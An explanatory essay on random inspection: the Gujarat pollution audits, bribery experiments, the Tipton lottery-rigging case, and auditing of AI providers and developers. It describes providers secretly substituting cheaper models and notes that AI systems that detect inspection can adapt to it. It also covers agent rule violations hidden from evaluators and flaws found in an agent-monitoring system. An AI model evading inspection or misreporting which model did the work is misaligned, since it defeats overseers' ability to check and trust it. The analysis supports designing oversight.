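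When the accuracy payments began in the second year, reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others, which suggests that the payments had an effect. There is also tentative evidence that back-checks improved accuracy. Late in the experiment, the colleges began to back-check some plants under the old system too, and auditors who had recently been back-checked there reported more accurately at those plants. Neither comparison was randomised, so another change at the same time could explain the results.

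The accuracy payments alone were probably not enough to keep auditors honest. The researchers estimated that taking the measurements cost about 26,000 rupees per audit, including travel. An auditor who invented every reading would have saved that amount and lost at most 17,500 rupees in pay. The average auditor must have had another reason to measure honestly, such as the fear of losing future work or a licence.

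The experiment also did not test public draws. The researchers assigned the auditors and chose the back-checks themselves, and everyone else had to trust them. The plants still knew the date of each audit visit in advance, so they could switch on their filters for the day.

### When the official can also take a bribe

The Gujarat reform relied on honest back-checkers. Shen, Betz and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Truthful Reporting of Polluting Firms by Rotating Inspectors*, tested what happens when everyone in the chain can profit from a false report. In their laboratory game, modeled on an emissions trading scheme, a firm needs permits for its emissions and saves money by underreporting them.

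Three players took part in each round. The firm reported its emissions and could offer a bribe, the verifier approved or corrected the report, and an official decided whether to check it. The firm and the verifier could discuss a deal in a chat window, but neither could talk to the official. If the official caught them, both earned nothing for the rest of that six-round part of the experiment.

The payoffs in Shen, Betz and Ortmann (2014), *Can staff-rotation of verifiers and local regulators improve truthful reporting*, show why repeated dealings can protect corruption. Suppose a permit costs 6 and a firm saves 30 by hiding five units of emissions. It offers a bribe that brings the verifier and the official 12 each. An official who keeps quiet earns a salary of 36 plus the bribe, or 48. Checking costs 18 but brings a reward equal to the 30 the firm saved, so the official earns 60 and, in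 a single round, does better to check. But after a check, the official earns only the salary in each remaining round. If the same firm would have kept paying bribes, checking gains the official 12 once and loses 12 in every later round, so the official does better to keep quiet when there is more than one later round.

The experiment compared groups that stayed together with groups in which the verifier, the official or both changed each round. When both changed, firms reported significantly more truthfully and verifiers approved fewer false reports. The benefit of changing only one is doubtful, because it had no such effect in the published results. In the earlier version, with 198 participants, changing only the officials also reduced successful under-reporting, though by less than changing both (regression coefficients of −0.35 and −0.53).

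No form of rotation significantly changed how the officials behaved. The firms and verifiers seem to have become more cautious because they could not tell what a new official would do. Some under-reporting continued in every version of the game. Strangers who reached a deal needed only two or three lines of chat per round on average.

The players risked only their earnings from the session, whereas a real verifier could lose their career, so the amount of corruption in the experiment is weak evidence of how common it is elsewhere. The effect of rotation is better evidence, and it suggests that a second layer of inspection gives limited protection if the same people keep meeting.

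### The lottery insider

An organisation that runs a draw can be independent of everyone with an interest in the result and still employ someone who rigs it. The Multi-State Lottery Association, an Iowa non-profit, ran the Hot Lotto game for several American states and supplied other lotteries with computers that picked random numbers. Eddie Tipton was its director of information security. According to The Gazette, his job included writing the number-picking software for games in 37 state and territorial lotteries.

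According to the Houston Press, the draw room was under video surveillance day and night, its computers had no internet connection, and only a handful of people, including Tipton, had access.

The Wisconsin Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2016) explains how the draws became predictable. Wisconsin had bought three of the association's machines for its Megabucks game, in which players choose six numbers from 1 to 49. Someone had replaced one file in the software with an altered version that took over only after 8 p.m. on a Wednesday or Saturday that was the 147th, 327th or 363rd day of the year. It then calculated the seed from known facts, such as the machine's name and the range of numbers in the game. Anyone who knew the formula could work out the winning numbers in advance.

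Robert Rhodes, a friend of Tipton's, told investigators that Tipton had given him index cards with sets of numbers to play. One of the sets won a $2 million jackpot on 29 December 2007, the 363rd day of the year.

An examiner later found that four of the more than 300 Megabucks draws between December 2007 and December 2010 met the conditions. The machines worked normally on other evenings, and even the four rigged results looked random to anyone without the formula, so counting how often each number came up would not have exposed the fraud.

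An outside review of the software also failed, because the file on the machines was not the one the association had submitted to the reviewers. According to Rhodes, Tipton said he had swapped the files while preparing the program on camera, with an outside auditor watching online. His version had the same size and checksum as the submitted file. A checksum is a short number that is meant to change when the file changes.

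### How investigators found the fraud

A ticket bought in Des Moines on 23 December 2010 won a Hot Lotto jackpot of $16.5 million six days later, according to the appeal judgment in *State of Iowa vs. Eddie Tipton* (Vaitheswaran, 2016). The winner had a year to claim the prize. Hours before the deadline, lawyers for a trust based in Belize produced the ticket but would not say who had bought it. The Iowa Lottery refused to pay and asked for a criminal investigation, according to GGB News' *Supreme court overturns rigging conviction*.

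The case stalled until 2014, when investigators released a video of the buyer, and Tipton's colleagues recognised him. A jury convicted him in 2015. Prosecutors suggested at the trial that he had installed a self-deleting program, but they later learned that this theory may have been wrong, as the Daily Herald's *Court says Iowa lottery rigging investigation took too long* (2017) reports. The Iowa Supreme Court overturned the verdict because prosecutors had filed some of the charges too late, but Tipton then pleaded guilty to a wider scheme and received a sentence of up to 25 years.

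Both Iowa computers were wiped in December 2010, according to Courthouse News, but the best technical evidence survived by luck because Wisconsin had kept its old machines in locked storage. The examiner found the altered file on them, recreated the conditions of the four draws and got the same winning numbers.

### What would have stopped it

Iowa already used a simple public safeguard. The Iowa Supreme Court describes how officials flipped a coin before each draw to decide which of two computers would pick the numbers. Tipton could not control the coin, but the buyer covered both outcomes by playing two sets of numbers, one for each computer. An honest input protects a draw only if it leaves too many possible results for a cheat to cover. Megabucks has 13,983,816 combinations, but with the coin flip, a cheat who can predict each computer's numbers has a one in two chance of winning with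 one ticket and is certain to win with two.

If officials had rolled 20 dice in public to make the seed, Tipton could not have known it when he bought tickets. But an altered program could still have picked numbers without using that seed, so the lottery would also have had to publish the program and the seed, as Colorado does for its election audits. Anyone who ran the published program with that seed would then have seen that the rigged machine's numbers didn't match, and the fraud would have come to light after the first rigged draw instead of eight years later.

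A draw that people can watch but not recompute is less secure. In 1980, plotters in Pennsylvania weighted the balls in a three-digit lottery so that the digits drawn would almost certainly be 4s and 6s. The result was 666, and unusual betting led to their discovery.

Someone like Tipton, who wanted to win jackpots, would pose little threat to an employer that uses state lottery numbers to choose its inspections. But an insider could still warn a friend about an inspection without anyone noticing.

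### Choosing and paying the inspector

The Gujarat auditors had a reason to please the plants. If the employer chose the inspection firm, the firm would have a reason to please the employer, perhaps by skipping visits or inspecting wherever a manager told it to. So neither side should choose alone. The two sides could agree on a list of qualified firms and let a public draw assign one to each job.

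Who pays the auditor also matters, because an auditor whose client can delay or reduce the fee has a reason to be lenient, even if someone else chose the auditor. Duflo and colleagues knew of no market in which someone other than the audited party hires the auditor. Shen and colleagues' 2014 survey of emissions trading schemes includes a few partial exceptions. Of 13 existing or planned schemes that required verification, polluters chose the verifier in nine. In Chongqing, Hubei and South Korea a public authority chose the verifier but the polluter paid, and in Shanghai either the polluter or the authority could choose and pay. If the client has to pay, it should pay a fixed fee before the visit.

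Duflo and colleagues point out that a financial auditor needs time to learn a client's books, so it may be better to assign auditors for several years than to change them often. Longer assignments also give the auditor and client more time to start colluding, which makes second visits by someone else more important.

Even a small sample of second visits, or back-checks, can catch an auditor who cheats regularly. Suppose an auditor makes 15 visits a year and each has a 20% chance of a back-check. The chance that no visit is back-checked is 0.8¹⁵, or 3.5%. One mismatch is weak evidence, since pollution varies from day to day, but an auditor who invents all the readings will have several mismatches in the same direction.

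### Who checks the checker

The back-checkers may be no more honest than the auditors. Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that they observed the reform for only two years and that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors. Adding another layer of inspectors to watch the back-checkers doesn't solve the problem, because the new inspectors might be dishonest too.

Extra layers of inspection add little cost, but they do not help if everyone in the chain is willing to take a bribe. In the employer's game, inspecting with probability 0.25 costs 3 a day. Repeating a fifth of those inspections adds 0.6, repeating a fifth of the repeats adds 0.12, and an endless series would bring the total to 3.75. The employer would still make 36.25 a day, compared with 20 without commitment. With a fifth of inspections repeated, an inspector who saves 12 by not looking would be deterred only if he lost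 at least 60 when a back-check revealed it.

The chain of checkers can stop after one step for the draw itself, because employees, unions and journalists can each check a published draw on a computer in a fraction of a second. One honest person who checks is enough to expose a false result, so nobody has to trust an official checker. By contrast, a second set of measurements at a Gujarat plant cost about 26,000 rupees, and someone had to trust the people who took them. A public draw can also pick which visits a second inspector repeats, so that a corrupt manager cannot steer the back-checks towards visits that were done honestly.

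Even a perfect draw answers only part of the objection, because it does not show whether the inspector looked properly. Somebody still has to repeat some of the inspections, which is not always possible. A factory's chimney will probably still be dirty ten days later, but a day's shirking may leave no evidence.

For such cases, the employer could test the inspector with a planted violation. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal of this kind by Rahman (2012), in which the person in charge secretly changes something at random and sees whether the monitor reports it. The employer could ask an employee to shirk, with full pay, on a day when an inspection is due. Each test would cost 100 in lost output, so testing one inspection in 20 would cost 1.25 a day on average. To deter an inspector who saves 12 by not looking, the penalty for missing a planted violation would have to be at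 least 240. The employee could still warn the inspector, so the employer should pick a different person each time and seal the name beforehand. The sealed name would also prove afterwards that the employee had permission to shirk.

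## Random checks on AI providers and developers

A company that buys text or code from an AI provider often cannot see which model produced it. The provider runs the models on its own computers, so it can promise an expensive model and secretly use a cheaper one. Researchers call this model substitution. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of detection methods, which found that substitution is hard to detect from the responses alone.

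Here the customer acts as the employer and the provider as the employee. The provider works if it uses the promised model and shirks if it substitutes a cheaper one. The customer inspects by paying for a closer evaluation of the output, perhaps by a human expert.

The roles are less clear when an auditor checks an AI developer, a company that trains models. The public wants the developer to follow safety rules, so the public is roughly the employer, the developer is the employee and the auditor is a third party. But the developer usually chooses the auditor, much as the factories in Gujarat did. It may be tempted to pick a lenient one, which is a different problem from a customer being tempted to skip a check.

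### Checking one module in ten

In an example from Saig and colleagues, an organisation has a model write code, runs a first evaluation, and commits to inspecting a random 10% of the modules that pass.

A 10% chance of inspection deters substitution only if the provider stands to lose enough. Suppose, as in the employer's game, that the fee for each module is 60, the promised model costs the provider 15 more than the cheaper one, and a close evaluation costs the customer 12. If the customer withholds only the fee for the module it inspected, substitution saves the provider 15 and loses it 6 on average, so the provider will substitute every time.

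The customer could instead withhold payment for a whole batch of 100 modules if any of the ten it inspects fails. Substituting on a single module would then lose the provider 600 on average. But evaluations are sometimes wrong, and if a close evaluation failed 1% of good modules, the customer would withhold payment for almost one in ten honest batches. Saig and colleagues point out that a provider facing this sort of risk may decide that the better model is not worth its cost.

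The customer should also make the draw after receiving the code, because a system that can tell when it is being inspected responds to the result of the draw rather than the odds of inspection.

### Why there may be no best odds

In the model Saig and colleagues study, the customer first gets a cheap, coarse signal of quality, such as the length of an answer or the result of a few tests. The customer then decides whether to pay for a closer evaluation, and pays the provider based on what it has learned. It can withhold all payment but cannot fine the provider.

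Suppose the customer can commit to its odds of inspecting and can pay any amount. With the payoffs above and an output worth 100, it could pay only when it inspects a module and finds good work. To cover the provider's cost of 15, that payment must be 15 divided by the odds.

| Odds of inspection | Payment after a good inspection | Average cost of inspecting | Customer's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
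| 1 | 15 | 12 | 73 |
| 0.25 | 60 | 3 | 82 |
| 0.01 | 1,500 | 0.12 | 84.88 |
| 0.0001 | 150,000 | 0.0012 | 84.9988 |

The payoff gets ever closer to 85 but never reaches it, so whatever odds the customer chooses, lower ones would be better.

Theorem 5.1 in the paper shows that this happens very generally. With any contract that sometimes uses a costly inspection, the customer can halve the odds of inspection, double every payment that follows one, and reduce the payments made without inspection so that their average contribution stays the same. The provider then expects the same pay as before for each model it could use, and the customer spends less on inspections. The only exception is when the customer could do equally well without ever paying for an inspection.

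Saig and colleagues regard these contracts as impractical, because the largest payment grows without limit and even a slight dislike of risk would deter a provider. Providers would also find the contracts very hard to trust if the customer drew in private. When the chance of inspection is 0.01, the customer saves 1,512 by skipping an inspection of good work. An honest draw would leave 100 modules in a row uninspected 37% of the time, so a provider could do a great deal of unpaid work before it had reason to complain.

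Ezra, Leonardi and Russo (2024) run into the same difficulty in *Contracts with Inspections* and avoid it by allowing an inspection only to reduce the payment. Saig and colleagues also consider this restriction, under which a customer never pays more after an inspection than it would have paid without one. The employer's game already had this feature, because the employee gets at most the wage of 60 with or without an inspection. That is why the game had a definite best probability of 0.25.

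Under their other restriction, the customer commits only to the payments, which a contract can specify, and decides whether to inspect after it has seen the first signal. Either restriction guarantees that a best contract exists (Theorem 5.3).

### What indifference does without commitment

A customer that has not committed to its odds of inspecting will inspect at random only if it is equally well off whether or not it inspects. In the employer's game, this required the employee to shirk one day in five, but Saig and colleagues found a case in which it requires no shirking.

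The provider in their example has three models. Two cost it nothing, and the third, which the customer wants, costs it 1. A close check costs the customer 1.

| Model | Cost to the provider | Passes the first check | Passes the close check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model A | 0 | 50% | 60% |
| Cheap model B | 0 | 60% | 40% |
| Promised model | 1 | 60% | 60% |

The first check gives some evidence against model A but none against model B, and the close check does the reverse. The customer pays nothing for output that fails the first check and sometimes runs the close check on output that passes.

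| Contract | Odds of a close check after a pass | Customer's average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Always check | 1 | 6.6 |
| Committed odds, inspection can only reduce pay | 0.625 | 6.375 |
| No commitment to odds | 0.525 | 6.315 |

The provider receives 6 on average in each case, and the rest is the cost of close checks. Random inspection without commitment therefore saves nearly half the inspection cost, but only about 4% of the total. This is an example of Theorem 5.6, which shows that random inspection is sometimes strictly better than a fixed rule under either restriction.

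We can work out the payments behind the last row. The customer pays about 10.5 if the output passes the first check and the customer skips the close check. If the customer makes the close check, it pays 15.9 for a pass and nothing for a failure. Output from the promised model passes the close check 60% of the time, so the average payment is about 9.5. Adding the cost of the close check brings the customer's total to about 10.5, the same as skipping it.

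The customer is willing to inspect even when it is sure the provider is honest, because the promised model fails the close check 40% of the time and the payment the customer then withholds covers the cost of inspecting. In the employer's game, an honest employee always passed, so an inspection could pay for itself only by catching a shirker.

But an indifferent customer has no reason to choose 0.525 over any other odds, just as the indifferent employer had no reason to choose 0.25. With these payments, the provider would do better with model B if the odds were lower and with model A if they were higher. Slightly larger payments would let the odds vary a little in either direction, but the provider would still have to believe that the odds lay within that range.

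A public draw would fit this contract well because an indifferent customer, unlike the employer, loses nothing by obeying it. Even in a single transaction, the customer would not need a reputation to protect or the threat of a fine to stay honest. The provider would also need to see the result of the close check. If only the customer saw it, the customer could save 15.9 by reporting a pass as a failure, so both sides would do better if an independent evaluator reported the result.

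Saig and colleagues also show that if no contract with a fixed inspection rule can get the provider to use a particular model, no contract with a random rule can either (Theorem 5.4). Randomness can only reduce the cost of obtaining good work, and by no more than the expected cost of inspecting every output. Finding the best contract can also be computationally intractable. With a fixed inspection rule, it is tractable if the provider has only a few models or if the two evaluations are independent for the provider's most expensive model.

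### What the experiments tested

Saig and colleagues then calculated contracts from real data on language models. In the first case, a provider could answer questions with one of three older OpenAI models. The data covered 805 prompts. The cheap signal was whether an answer was longer than 250 characters, and the expensive evaluation was a human comparison with an answer from another model, GPT-4 Turbo.

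The best contract sends every short answer for comparison and pays $0.47 if the human prefers it. It pays $0.03 for a long answer without a comparison. The customer gains $1.00 per answer on average, 14% more than under the best contract that cannot adapt to the first signal. This assumes that an answer better than GPT-4 Turbo's is worth $2 to the customer.

The second case used 500 software bugs and six OpenAI models. The customer ran two tests on the provider's code and could then pay for eight more. When tests were cheap, the customer did best to run the extra ones after the code passed both of the first two. At a higher price, it was best to run them after the code failed both, and at a still higher price, not to run them at all.

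These results are good evidence that a customer can use a low-effort first look to decide where closer evaluation is worth the effort. They don't test whether a provider would believe that a draw was random, because the rule for inspecting answers was fixed and no real provider or customer made any choices. A provider knows which of its answers were short, so it could notice a missing evaluation much as an employee notices a missed date on a fixed schedule.

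### The Illinois audit law

Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of the developers of the most powerful AI models. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026, requires large developers to have an audit every year from 2028. A developer counts as large if it had revenue above $500 million in the previous year and trains a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The auditor checks whether the developer has published a plan for managing catastrophic risks and followed it, among other duties.

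The developer chooses the auditor and may pay for the work, but the payment cannot depend on the findings. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor gets access to all the material it reasonably needs, and the developer has to publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

The rule on payment removes one reason for auditors to be lenient. But the audit provisions lack most of the protections in the Gujarat reform, including random assignment of auditors, a central fund and repeat checks. A developer that disliked a strict report could hire a different auditor the following year. The Act's definitions also do not settle what counts as a "financial interest", so it is unclear whether an auditor could sell the developer other services.

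An annual audit follows a predictable schedule, so it is better suited to checking documents and lasting procedures than to catching brief lapses that leave no record. The Act does not require the auditor to sample anything at random, although an auditor could choose to.

According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois's attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A first fine would be less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any developer the audit rule covers. A developer that could save more than that by breaking a rule would need another reason to comply, such as fear of bad publicity.

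Before the law passed, an industry group objected that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements without national standards, as CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports. The bill's House sponsor replied that both specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work. Vague standards also make leniency harder to detect, because a second auditor who disagreed with the first might just have made a different judgement.

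### Auditors that the companies invited in

In September 2026 President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary. The companies promised internal controls, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the rest. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, and none of the four measures involves a random draw.

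Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells assessments of this kind. Desai (2026) asks in *Schellman CEO* who will audit the auditors, under a headline about a "giant loophole" in the accord.

Anthropic and OpenAI have pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two companies already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. An evaluator with a valuable partnership to protect has a reason to be lenient even if its fee for the evaluation is fixed.

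Anthropic later agreed stricter terms with METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, evaluators may not hold shares in the developer or take funding from it. Six METR employees get access similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment team. Anthropic cannot prevent METR from publishing, but it can ask for redactions in a few categories fixed in advance, such as details of a model's architecture.

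OpenAI signed agreements in November 2026 with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the evaluators may see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

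Apollo's terms show how a developer can influence a report without choosing its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose that and explain how the refusal limits the findings.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Announced random selection |
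|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois law | Developer | Developer may pay | None |
| White House accord | Each company | Left open | None |
| Anthropic and Accenture | Anthropic | Anthropic | None |
| Anthropic and METR | Anthropic | Not Anthropic | None |
| OpenAI's four evaluators | OpenAI | Unclear | None |

An evaluator that a developer has chosen can still do useful work. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. But the developers chose organisations with a reputation for independence at a time of intense public pressure. Voluntary accords and agreements that a company can decline to renew do not guarantee that developers will keep choosing such organisations.

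A public draw from an agreed list of evaluators would stop a developer from picking the most lenient one. But few organisations can do the work, so the list would be short, and METR already evaluates both Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Choosing what the evaluators read

Random selection may be more useful once the evaluators are inside the company. Suppose a developer has 10,000 records of work its AI agents have done for the company, and the agents broke a rule in 50 of them. The evaluators have time to read 600. The developer could leave out all 50 if it picked which records they read. If the evaluators pick at random instead, the chance that they miss all 50 is below 5%.

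Evaluators with full access might find more violations by following their suspicions, as Gujarat's regulator did when it inspected factories. But if they found nothing, nobody could infer much about the records they left unread. A random sample with no violations would be good evidence that violations were rare. The evaluators could split their time between the two methods and report the results separately.

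If the developer supplies the list of records, a public draw from that list needs the same safeguards as a draw from the employer's list of staff. The sampling protocol by Karamuk and colleagues could select the sample without revealing the records to the public. The evaluators could then publish the number of violations in the sample even if the developer asked them to redact the details.

Records of real work also avoid part of a problem that outside evaluators have with artificial tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative beyond the settings tested, as WUSF's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports. A random sample of real work comes from the setting that matters, at least until the developer changes the model or gives it new tasks.

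The evaluators still have to recognise the violations they read. If they noticed only half of them, they would need a sample of 1,200 instead of 600 to have the same chance of finding at least one.
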